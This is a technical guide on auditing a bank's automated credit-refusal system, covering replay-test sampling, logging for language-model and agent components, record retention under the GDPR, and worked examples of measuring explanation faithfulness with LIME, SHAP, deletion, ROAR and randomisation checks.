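The calculation behind the earlier sample of 200 refusal letters works for any sample size n. If the bank can't reconstruct a share p of all decisions, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

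p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large samples, this is close to 3/n.

| Sample | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

If the bank can trace every refusal in a sample of 60, up to about 240 of its 5,000 refusals could still be untraceable. With a sample of 300, that limit falls to about 50.

A threshold of zero failures is strict for the larger sample. Even if the true failure rate were 0.5 per cent, the bank would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one failure in 300. The assessor could allow one or two if the bank finds the cause of each and checks for other affected decisions.

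The overall rate can also be acceptable when a whole week's records are missing. Suppose the bank lost every record from a week with 100 refusals, or 2 per cent of the year's total. A random sample of 60 would have about a 30 per cent chance of including none of them. The assessor should add cases from days with outages or software updates, as well as cases in which the officer overrode the recommendation, since overrides are rare. The assessor must leave these extra cases out of the percentages above because they weren't chosen at random.

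### When the same input gives a different output

The trees always give the same score for the same input, apart from rounding. But suppose the software company uses an outside language model to word the refusal letters. The model's supplier may update it without notice while keeping its name. In a replay test, the letters would then stop matching from some date, even though neither the bank nor the software company had changed anything that day.

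The company can detect such updates sooner by sending the model the same test cases every day and logging the answers. It can also ask the supplier for a fixed, dated version. But once the supplier withdraws that version, nobody outside the supplier can rerun it, and the stored letter is the only evidence of what the model wrote.

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the wording may differ even when nothing has changed. Turning off this randomness helps but doesn't guarantee identical text, because small rounding differences can change which word the model picks. Instead of requiring an exact match, the assessor could generate each letter 20 times and count how often it gives the same reasons as the original. If that happens only 13 times, the reasons the applicant received depended partly on chance, which is a finding about the system even if the log is perfect.

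AI agents, which choose their own steps and use tools such as databases and web searches, are even harder to check. If the bank used an agent to verify applicants' employment, it might look up an employer, read the company's website and then decide to search a public register. Each result affects the next step, and a website may have changed by the time of the test.

The log must contain the agent's instructions, every request it sent, every answer it received and any human approval, all under one case number, so that the assessor can replay the case with the stored answers instead of the live tools. Even if each step has a 99 per cent chance of a complete record, only about 74 per cent of 30-step cases will be complete, assuming gaps occur independently (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). The agent should also have no permission to edit or delete its log.

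### Keeping records and protecting privacy

A log detailed enough to reproduce a bank's refusal of credit contains the applicant's income, debts and missed payments. The GDPR requires the bank to collect no more personal data than it needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. Applicants can also ask the bank to erase their data. There are exceptions, including for data the bank needs to comply with a legal obligation or handle legal claims, so it may not have to delete the record of a disputed refusal.

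Removing names from the log doesn't fully protect applicants, because a combination of thirty facts can still identify someone. It also makes the log less useful to them. An assessor could replay a nameless record, but the bank couldn't find it when the applicant complained. It is better to replace the name with a code and keep the list that links codes to names in a separate system that only a few employees can open.

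The bank should base the retention period on how long applicants have to complain or go to court, and delete the personal data when that period ends. It should keep a short note of each deletion, with the date and the rule that required it, but without the deleted data. Without these notes, the bank could claim that any lost record was deleted for privacy. In the replay test, the assessor should sample only decisions still within the retention period and count any record that has already been deleted as a failure. The assessor should judge separately whether the period is long enough, because otherwise a bank that deletes everything after a week could get a perfect score.

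### What a perfect trace leaves unexplained

Reproducing all 300 decisions exactly wouldn't tell the refused applicant why the score was 14.2 per cent. It would show that version 3.2 produces this score from these thirty values, but the reasons would still be spread over 400 trees. A rerun also repeats any original mistakes, so if the bureau's report listed another person's debts, the assessor would get the same wrong score as the bank. A record that the officer had the file open for four minutes doesn't show whether they considered rejecting the recommendation.

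However, after the test the assessor has a working copy of the model that scored the applicant. The assessor can remove the missed payment from the input, run the model again and check whether the score falls, as the refusal letter implies it should.

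## Measuring whether an explanation matches the model

Suppose the refusal letter gives a missed payment as the main reason for the score of 14.2 per cent. The assessor changes the number of missed payments from one to zero, runs version 3.2 again and gets 10.9 per cent, so the missed payment did raise the score. Then the assessor restores the missed payment, lowers the applicant's debts from €11,400 to €4,000 and gets 9.1 per cent, which is below the cutoff. The missed payment was a reason for the refusal, but the debts mattered more.

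That result depends on the choice of €4,000. With €10,000, the score might hardly have changed. A fact can be important only compared with some alternative, so most explanation methods and faithfulness measures need a reference value for each input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output responds to a stated set of changes, provided the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. The assessor should write down the changes and the tolerance before testing.

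### Four kinds of explanation, worked by hand

The 400 trees are too many to work through on paper, but a formula with three yes-or-no inputs can show how the methods work:

score = 0.2 + 0.3I + 0.2R + 0.2IJ

I is 1 if the applicant has a sufficient income, R is 1 for a good repayment record, and J is 1 for long employment. Each is otherwise 0. A higher score is better here, unlike with the bank's score. Long employment helps only applicants who also have a sufficient income, because the product IJ is 0 unless both are 1. The score is 0.9 for an applicant with all three and 0.2 for a reference applicant with none. An explanation has to account for the difference of 0.7.

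Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around one case. The software makes many altered copies of the case, runs the black box on each, and looks for a simple formula g that gives similar results. It minimises the following error, plus a penalty for complexity:

error = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the black box's output for the altered copy z. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original grows, and the user sets σ to decide how far "local" extends.

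The small example has only eight possible applicants, so LIME can use them all. If each changed input halves the weight, the best fit is about 0.111 + 0.433I + 0.200R + 0.133J. If all eight count equally, it is 0.15 + 0.4I + 0.2R + 0.1J. Both are correct for their own neighbourhood, but they give 0.88 and 0.85, slightly below the applicant's 0.9.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, always adds up to the model's output. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each input causes:

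φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. There are n inputs, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

In the example, income adds 0.3 if it comes before employment and 0.5 if it comes after. Each happens in half the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.4. The repayment record always adds 0.2. Employment adds nothing before income and 0.2 after it, which averages 0.1. The three values sum to 0.7, the total the inputs add together. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that only Shapley values have this property and two others: an absent input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes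 at least as much in every combination.

The bank's model can't run without all thirty inputs, so the software must fill in the missing ones to calculate v(S). It can use values from other applicants without checking that they fit the rest of the file, but this creates impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job. Or it can use only values that are plausible given the known inputs, but then an input the model never uses can get credit because it is correlated with one the model does use. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent of one another. For a letter that must describe the procedure "actually applied", the assessor should prefer the first approach, because it credits only inputs that affect the output.

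Thirty inputs have more than a billion combinations. KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values from a sample of these combinations. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate the values exactly in far fewer steps, so it is the natural choice for the loan model.

Saliency maps, the usual explanation for images, colour each pixel according to how strongly it affects the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which the output changes as one pixel changes slightly. If the inputs of the loan formula could vary smoothly, the gradient for the applicant with all three would be 0.5 for income, 0.2 for the repayment record and 0.2 for employment. These add up to 0.9 instead of 0.7 because the bonus for having both income and employment counts twice. A refinement, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to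 the case, which here gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the same as the Shapley values. Neither gradient method works for the bank's trees, because their output is constant between thresholds and the gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere.

A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "with debts of €4,000, the bank would have approved the loan". This is the easiest kind of explanation to check, since one run of the model shows whether the decision changes. Checking that no smaller change would have been enough is harder. The assessor first has to decide what counts as smaller, for example whether €2,000 less debt is a smaller change than another year in the same job, and then search for such a change. A correct counterfactual may also leave out the main reason for the score, because several minor changes together could bring the applicant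 below the cutoff.

### How well the simple model fits

For LIME, the weighted error is itself a measure of faithfulness. Dividing it by the weighted variation in the model's own output gives a figure that is easier to interpret:

R² = 1 − Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² / Σ π(z)(f(z) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the weighted average output. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit. In the example, R² is 0.97 when closer copies count more and 0.95 when all count equally. The fit is imperfect because a formula that only adds up the three inputs cannot reproduce the IJ term. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest showing users the estimated fit along with the explanation.

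Local fit works for any model that can score altered inputs. However, it measures the fit of LIME's whole formula, which might use ten inputs, while the bank's letter gives only three reasons. The assessor should calculate the fit using only what the applicant receives.

### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two measures that need only a ranking of the inputs by importance. To calculate the deletion score, the assessor removes the input ranked most important, then the next, and so on, and plots the model's output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. For the insertion score, the assessor starts with an empty or blurred image and adds the inputs in the same order, so a good ranking produces a large area.

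Petsiuk and colleagues wanted measures that didn't rely on human judgement of what should matter. A model may recognise a car partly by the road under it. An accurate explanation would then highlight the road as well as the car, but a person comparing that explanation with an outline of the car would wrongly mark it down.

For the loan formula, the mean of the four scores can stand in for the area:

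| Order of deletion | All inputs | One deleted | Two deleted | Three deleted | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, R, J | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.425 |
| J, R, I | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.575 |

The order I, R, J, which follows the Shapley values, has the lower mean and is therefore better. The average over all six possible orders is 0.517, which is the expected score of a random ranking. An assessor should always report this average too, because 0.425 is hard to interpret without it.

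In the insertion test, the order I, R, J gives scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.575. The order I, J, R gives the same scores, so the test doesn't show whether the repayment record or employment matters more, although one has twice the Shapley value of the other.

For text, researchers often use a related pair of measures on a chosen set of words:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the chosen inputs)

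sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the chosen inputs)

Good explanations have high comprehensiveness scores but low sufficiency scores. If the explanation for the loan applicant is income alone, comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) notes that little research has examined how these measures behave when a model performs poorly and has no real signal to rely on.

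All these measures assume that removing an input takes away information without adding any. Petsiuk and colleagues found this hard to achieve with images. A model may classify an oval region added to a blank canvas as a balloon, so they started insertion from a blurred image. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods is highly sensitive to such choices.

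In the loan case, replacing an applicant's income with zero would represent someone with no income rather than someone whose income is unknown, and the predicted risk would probably rise. The assessor could instead use the typical income among approved applicants, then repeat the test with the typical income among all applicants.

### Predicting the size of a change

An explanation that attaches numbers to its reasons also makes predictions about the model. If income has a value of 0.4 and employment 0.1, removing both should lower the score by 0.5. Infidelity, a measure that Yeh and colleagues proposed, is the average squared error of such predictions:

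infidelity = E[(dᵀφ − (f(x) − f(x − d)))²]

Here d is a change to the inputs, dᵀφ is the effect that the explanation predicts, and E is the average over the changes that the assessor chooses to test. Lower is better. The table compares the Shapley values with the gradient on every possible removal:

| Inputs removed | Actual fall | Shapley prediction | Gradient prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
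| R | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| J | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| I and R | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| I and J | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| R and J | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| All three | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Over all seven removals, the Shapley values have an infidelity of about 0.006 and the gradient about 0.011. But if the assessor removes only one input at a time, the Shapley values have an infidelity of about 0.007 and the gradient zero. An infidelity score therefore cannot be interpreted without the list of changes used to compute it. Different measures can also conflict, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) found for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

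Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes a simpler measure called the faithfulness estimate. It is the correlation between the values in the explanation and the changes in output when the software alters the inputs. When the software removes one input at a time, the estimate is 0.94 for the Shapley values in the example and 1 for the gradient. Doubling every value in the explanation would not change the correlation, so the measure suits a letter that ranks reasons better than one that states how many points each reason took off the score. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) calculated this and four other measures on a machine with a 14-core processor and 16 gigabytes of memory, so a bank could afford to do the same.

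Results can be much worse on real models than in the small example. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested explanations of 116 features inside a language model by altering each feature and measuring the effect. The importance that SHAP assigned to a feature correlated only weakly with the size of its measured effect (0.26 to 0.28, depending on the classifier), and Integrated Gradients did about equally well. Neither method reliably predicted the direction of the effect. Good mathematical properties therefore don't guarantee that a method is faithful, although this result is little evidence about decision trees with thirty named inputs.

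Yeh and colleagues also proposed max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the explanation when the input changes by no more than a distance r:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, for every y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Assessors usually prefer a low max-sensitivity, because two nearly identical applicants should get similar explanations. But max-sensitivity measures stability, and a stable explanation can be wrong. A letter that gave income as the reason in every case would have a sensitivity of zero. A faithful explanation must change when the reasons for the model's output change. In the small example, when an applicant loses only their income, the Shapley values correctly change from 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0, 0.2 and 0, a distance of 0.41. Max-sensitivity suits models whose output varies smoothly. In the bank's trees, an applicant earning €30,001 can follow a different path from one earning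 €29,999, so a sudden change in the letter may be accurate.

### Removing inputs and retraining

A model may fail on an image with most of its pixels missing, even if those pixels were unimportant, because the image looks unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent when they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels. A new model trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the original fall was due to the unfamiliarity of the images rather than the loss of information.

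Their solution, called ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the inputs of every case in the training and test data.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of them, such as 30 per cent, with an average value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training data and measure its accuracy on the altered test data. Repeat this several times, since training involves chance.
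4. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after removing the same share at random. A good explanation method causes a larger fall.

Hooker and colleagues first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. They ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they began to remove the four informative inputs.

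They then tested 18 ways of estimating importance on three sets of photographs, training five models for each combination of method, data set and share removed. The basic methods, including gradients and Integrated Gradients, were no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many estimates from slightly noisy copies of an image, were much better.

A good ROAR score can also be misleading. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred saliency maps before running the test. Blurring can't add any information about the model, but one type of blur improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74. This is probably because blurred maps remove solid patches of an image, which are harder to fill in than scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, removing half of the pixels at random left a retrained model with 71 per cent accuracy,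 while removing a random rectangle of the same area left it with 28 per cent, even though neither choice depended on the original model's reasons.

ROAR would be a poor test of the bank's letters, even though retraining the 400 trees would take little compute. It evaluates a method over a whole data set, so it can't show that one letter is wrong. It also measures the accuracy of new models, which may use the data differently from version 3.2. For example, if the file contains both monthly and yearly income, removing one may have no effect because the new model can use the other. ROAR is more useful to a developer choosing an explanation method for a neural network with many inputs.

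### Models whose reasons are known

An assessor can also test an explanation method on a model when they already know which inputs the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models that classified book and DVD reviews as positive or negative based on at most ten words per review, and checked how many of those words each method recovered. LIME found more than 90 per cent on average. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, because changing a single input often has no effect on a tree's output.

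Suppose the loan model's trees add the same penalty for high debts, a missed payment, or both. If an applicant has both, removing either fact alone would leave the score unchanged, and the assessor would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The assessor should therefore also change facts in combination.

A method may pass such tests on a simple model and still fail on a complicated one. Planting a known reason in a complicated model partly solves this. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues, who inserted artificial cue words into training texts, confirmed that the trained model relied on them, and checked whether explanations ranked them near the top. The software company could do the same by altering a copy of the loan data so that loans from one branch nearly always end in default. If a model trained on this data refuses people because of their branch but the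 letters give their income as the reason, the explanation software has failed.

### The randomisation check

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether explanations depend on the model at all. They replaced a neural network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until every layer was random. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers. An explanation of either kind of network should look very different from an explanation of the original.

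Plain gradients and GradCAM, which highlights the image regions that most influence a network's last layers, passed. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps of a bird still showed a bird after the network had lost everything it had learned. Adebayo and colleagues found such maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using any model. Integrated Gradients was an intermediate case because its maps looked much the same, but the pattern of positive and negative values changed. People therefore can't judge faithfulness by looking at a map.

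*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of a sanity check depends on the images and the task. In its tests, where each image contained more than one object but only one determined the correct answer, Guided BackProp highlighted that object and passed. So a failure on one data set doesn't prove that a method is useless everywhere. A pass doesn't prove much either, because an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong.

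To adapt the check to decision trees, the company can train a copy of the loan model on records with shuffled outcomes, then produce letters for the same 100 applicants from both models. If the software only picked out each applicant's most unusual fact, its letters would be plausible but identical for the two models. Sarpong and Commey's table of published randomisation results doesn't include LIME or TreeSHAP, so the assessor shouldn't assume that either would pass.

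### Choosing a test for the loan letters

| Measure | Main assumption | Suitable models |
|---|---|---|
| Local fit | The altered copies are realistic and the neighbourhood is the right size | Any model that is roughly linear near the case |
| Deletion and insertion | The replacement values carry no information of their own | Any model whose inputs have sensible replacements |
| Infidelity | The tested changes are the ones that matter to the reader | Any model, if the explanation gives numbers |
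| Max-sensitivity | Similar cases have similar reasons | Models with smooth output |
| ROAR | A retrained model relies on the same information as the original | Models that the assessor can retrain, with many inputs |
| Known reasons | Success on the test model carries over to the real one | Any type of model that someone can train for the purpose |
| Randomisation | A damaged model has different reasons from the original | Neural networks; other trained models if the labels are shuffled |

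A form of deletion best fits the bank's faithfulness criterion, which requires the letter to contain the facts that most raised the score. Suppose each letter gives three facts as reasons. The assessor replaces them with typical values for approved applicants and records how far the score falls. A computer then does the same for every other set of three facts. Thirty facts form 4,060 such sets, so 100 letters need about 406,000 runs of the model, which is a small job for decision trees.

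The assessor could count a letter as faithful if its reasons account for at least 90 per cent of the largest fall in the score that any three facts produce. For the refused applicant, the three facts in the letter might lower the score from 14.2 to 10.1 per cent, while the best three lower it to 7.6. The letter would then fail because it accounts for only 4.1 of the 6.6 percentage points, or 62 per cent. A threshold below 100 per cent allows for facts that are almost equally important.

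A deletion test checks the letter's reasons directly against the model. Comparing the letter with SHAP values would be quicker, but if the company also used SHAP to write the letter, the comparison would show only that its software copied the values correctly.

Recent advice is to report a score with its settings, because the score is useless without them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that researchers who hide parts of an image to explain a diagnosis report the number and size of the masks, compare several methods, and test faithfulness with deletion, insertion or ROAR. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for similar reasons. The bank's report should include the reference values, the tolerance and the model version, so that another assessor can repeat the test.

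### How many questions an explanation answers

A faithful letter may still leave out most of what the applicant wants to know. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, propose measuring this with a "degree of explainability". They start from the philosopher Peter Achinstein's theory that explaining something means answering questions about it in order to produce understanding.

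The assessor first lists the aspects that need explaining, such as the applicant's debts and the cutoff. Software splits the text into small details and combines each aspect with general questions such as why, how, what and when. A language model then rates how relevant each detail is as an answer. The software ignores ratings below a threshold, which Sovrano and Vitali set at 0.15, removes near-duplicates and adds up the rest. The score for a question q is the average over all aspects:

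R(q) = Σ P(a, q) / |A|

P(a, q) is the total relevance of the details about aspect a to question q, and |A| is the number of aspects. If two details about debts have ratings of 0.6 and 0.5 for "why", and one detail about the cutoff has 0.3, the score for "why" is (1.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.7. Averaging the scores for all the questions gives a single figure.

Sovrano and Vitali tried this on a credit-approval system. The system's average score was 0.46 when it showed only the decision and 1.52 when it also listed the factors that could change the result. When a different language model rated the answers, the averages were 0.23 and 0.86. The version that listed the factors still scored higher, but scores from different language models are not comparable, so a threshold such as "at least 1" would have no fixed meaning.

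The scores for single questions are less convincing. With the explanation included, "why" scored 1.53, but "where" scored 1.46 and "whose" 1.41, although a list of credit factors hardly answers either. This suggests that the language model was mostly detecting whether the text was on the right topic. The score also rises with the amount of text. In a second experiment, with different aspects, adding 58 web pages about credit raised the average from 1.19 to 18.75. People did better on a quiz when they had the extra pages, but the improvement was on questions that the original explanation couldn't answer.

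Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2022) note in *Metrics, Explainability and the European AI Act Proposal* that the measure works for any kind of model whose explanations can be expressed as text. But it doesn't test whether the text is true. The assessor could use it to find topics that the letter omits, such as the cutoff or the loan officer's role, but should give no credit for a high score until the letter has passed the deletion test.

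## What to do when explanations or their scores disagree

Two competent assessors can test the same refusal letter and get different results. If one replaces the applicant's debts with those of a typical approved applicant and the other uses those of someone who only just qualified, the letter may pass one test and fail the other. A faithfulness score depends on the chosen measure and reference values as well as on the model and the explanation, so the assessor has to justify both choices.

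### One decision, several accounts

The three-input loan formula was score = 0.2 + 0.3I + 0.2R + 0.2IJ, where I is a sufficient income, R a good repayment record and J long employment. For an applicant with all three, compared with a reference applicant who has none, the Shapley values are 0.4 for I, 0.2 for R and 0.1 for J.

Suppose the reference applicant already has long employment. That person still scores 0.2, because employment adds nothing without a sufficient income, so the difference to explain is still 0.7. Both applicants now have long employment, so it can't account for any of the difference, and income adds 0.5 in every order. The Shapley values become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.

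The choice of reference also changes which account looks more faithful. The table gives the infidelity of both accounts over all seven possible removals (lower is better).

| Shapley values for I, R and J | Reference has none of the three | Reference has long employment only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.011 | 0 |

The same thing happens with refusals. Suppose the bank approves scores of at least 0.5 and refuses someone with none of the three, who scores 0.2. Compared with an applicant who has all three, this person falls short by 0.4 for income, 0.2 for repayment and 0.1 for employment, so the letter would list three reasons. Compared with an applicant who has only a sufficient income and scores exactly 0.5, the same person falls short by 0.3, all of it for income, so the letter would list one.

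### How often explanation methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies who used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. One data scientist recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy contributed to the denial according to one method and weighed against it according to another.

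All but one of the 25 thought that numbers from different methods couldn't be compared, so the researchers based their six measures of agreement on order and direction instead. Suppose SHAP ranks debts first, a missed payment second and income third among the influences on an applicant's score, and indicates that all three raised it. LIME ranks the missed payment first, debts second and income third, and indicates that income lowered the score.

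| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three facts that both lists contain | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both lists contain in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same direction | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two orders | 0.5 |
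| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both lists put in the same order | 0.67 |

A company could truthfully report perfect agreement here or none, depending on the measure it chooses. Feature agreement and sign agreement are the relevant measures for a letter that lists reasons without ranking them.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four data sets. The methods disagreed more on records of 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 facts each, than on criminal-justice records with seven, possibly because more facts can be ordered in more ways. Disagreement over a neural network was similar to or stronger than disagreement over logistic regression, a much simpler model. On news texts, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between two gradient-based methods,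 Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, was 0.001.

The researchers also showed pairs of explanations to 25 practitioners and academics and asked which they would rely on. Their most common reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33 per cent) and how well the explanation matched their intuition (32 per cent). Intuition is a poor guide for an assessor because if the model refused an applicant over another person's debts, the true explanation would look wrong to anyone who knew the applicant.

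Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Half of them used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and another 36 per cent had no way of deciding. The paper's introduction combines these groups and reports that 86 per cent used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, but that figure comes from only 14 people.

### When faithfulness measures disagree too

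Faithfulness measures can conflict, so choosing the explanation with the best score doesn't resolve the disagreement. Suppose an applicant has high debts, a missed payment and short employment, and the letter has room for one reason. High debts, a missed payment or both add a total of 4 percentage points to the applicant's score, and short employment adds 2.

Removing the debts does not change the score, because the missed payment still adds the 4 points. Removing the short employment lowers the score by 2, so a letter that names employment does better on comprehensiveness. But the debts alone would produce 4 of the 6 points and short employment alone only 2, so a letter that names the debts does better on sufficiency. Neither measure is faulty, because comprehensiveness tests whether the score depended on the named fact, while sufficiency tests whether the fact was enough to produce the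 score.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. It argues that such measures share a standard, accuracy about the model's behaviour, but rest on different interpretations of what an explanation claims. A list of important facts doesn't by itself show which interpretation is right. Such conflicts also occur in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another.

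The choice of reference values, which replace the deleted inputs, can also change how explanation methods rank. *Back to the Baseline* reports deletion scores for more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking changed with these values. The paper also proves that this can happen with a linear model, which only multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. Integrated Gradients is among the methods with the best possible deletion score when zeros replace the deleted inputs, while plain gradients are among the best when random noise is added to those inputs instead. Someone could therefore choose the replacement to favor a particular method.

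Deletion also creates unrealistic inputs. In the paper's tests, every common replacement either removed information poorly or produced images unlike those the model was trained on. Insertion rankings were more stable across 11 replacements, but 80 per cent of the insertion score came from highly unrealistic images, so the stability is not reassuring. The loan model's trees would also return a score for an impossible applicant, but that score might reveal little about how the model scores real people.

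Correlated inputs can make an explanation wrong even when it predicts the model's output well. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the tool's scores and concluded that they depended on race. Rudin argues that age and criminal history were correlated with race in the data, so the formula could have matched the scores even if COMPAS never used race directly.

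Explanations can also differ because the models differ. Many models may fit the same loan records about equally well while relying on different facts. Rudin calls such a collection of models a Rashomon set. If the company retrained version 3.2 on slightly different records, the new version might be just as accurate but give the refused applicant a different main reason. Each letter could still be faithful to its own version. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that even readable models with similar accuracy can show significantly different patterns.

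Krishna and colleagues also note research showing that people can deceive explanation tools, so the software company should not be the only one to test its own explanations. An independent assessor should choose the settings and run the test on the stored copy of version 3.2.

### Choosing a test

The simplest precaution is to fix the explanation method, the measure and the reference values before anyone sees the results. This prevents the bank from trying ten settings and reporting the best one, and it makes results comparable from year to year. The assessor also needs a reason for each setting, because a setting chosen in advance can still be a bad one.

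Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different measures and reporting where they disagree. Reporting disagreement is useful to a regulator or developer, because it may reveal that facts interact or that the result depends on an arbitrary setting. It doesn't help an applicant, who needs one usable letter. The assessor shouldn't take a vote among the methods either, since several may share the same faulty assumption. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. But two methods can agree on a false reason, so the assessor would still have to test the explanations against the model.

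A better starting point is the claim in the letter. If the letter states that lower debts would have led to approval, the assessor need only lower the debts and check whether the decision changes to approval. If it names the three facts that most raised the score, the assessor should check whether those facts did raise it most, and a poor sufficiency score does not refute the claim. The claim must be specific enough to test. If a letter mentions only "factors relevant to your application", the bank should rewrite it before testing.

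*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* applies this approach to loan refusals in the United States, where lenders must state the principal reasons. The official interpretation of the rule gives two example methods. One compares the applicant with the average of people at or slightly above the passing score, and the other with the average of all applicants. The paper favours a reference close to the passing score because the refusal letter has to explain why the applicant didn't qualify, not why they fell short of an ideal customer. US rules don't bind the European bank, but the same argument applies to it.

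The paper also examines a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo developed, which uses Shapley values to select the reasons. In one hypothetical case, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 units to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 units equally, giving 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a letter with two reasons would name late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting the record of credit use alone would remove all 4 units. If that record was wrong, nothing in the letter would prompt the applicant to check it.

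The deletion test for the bank's letters would detect this. Replacing late payments and enquiries, the two factors named in the letter, lowers the risk score by 5.5 units, while replacing credit use and late payments lowers it by 7, the largest possible fall. The factors in the letter therefore produce 79 per cent of that fall, which is below the 90 per cent threshold.

For the loan model, the assessor should therefore keep the deletion test but take the replacement values from applicants who scored between 8 and 10 per cent, just inside the cutoff, instead of from all approved applicants. Before running the test, the assessor should record this choice and the rule that this test decides the verdict. The assessor should then repeat the test with values from typical approved applicants. If 96 of 100 letters pass the main test and only 88 pass the repeat, the bank meets its threshold of 95,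 but the report should include both figures.

### Does explainability cost accuracy?

The assessor could avoid part of the problem by requiring a model simple enough to read. The Guidelines say that greater explainability may reduce accuracy. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, which doesn't strictly contradict the Guidelines. The two positions differ on how often accuracy is lost and whether a company may assume the loss without checking.

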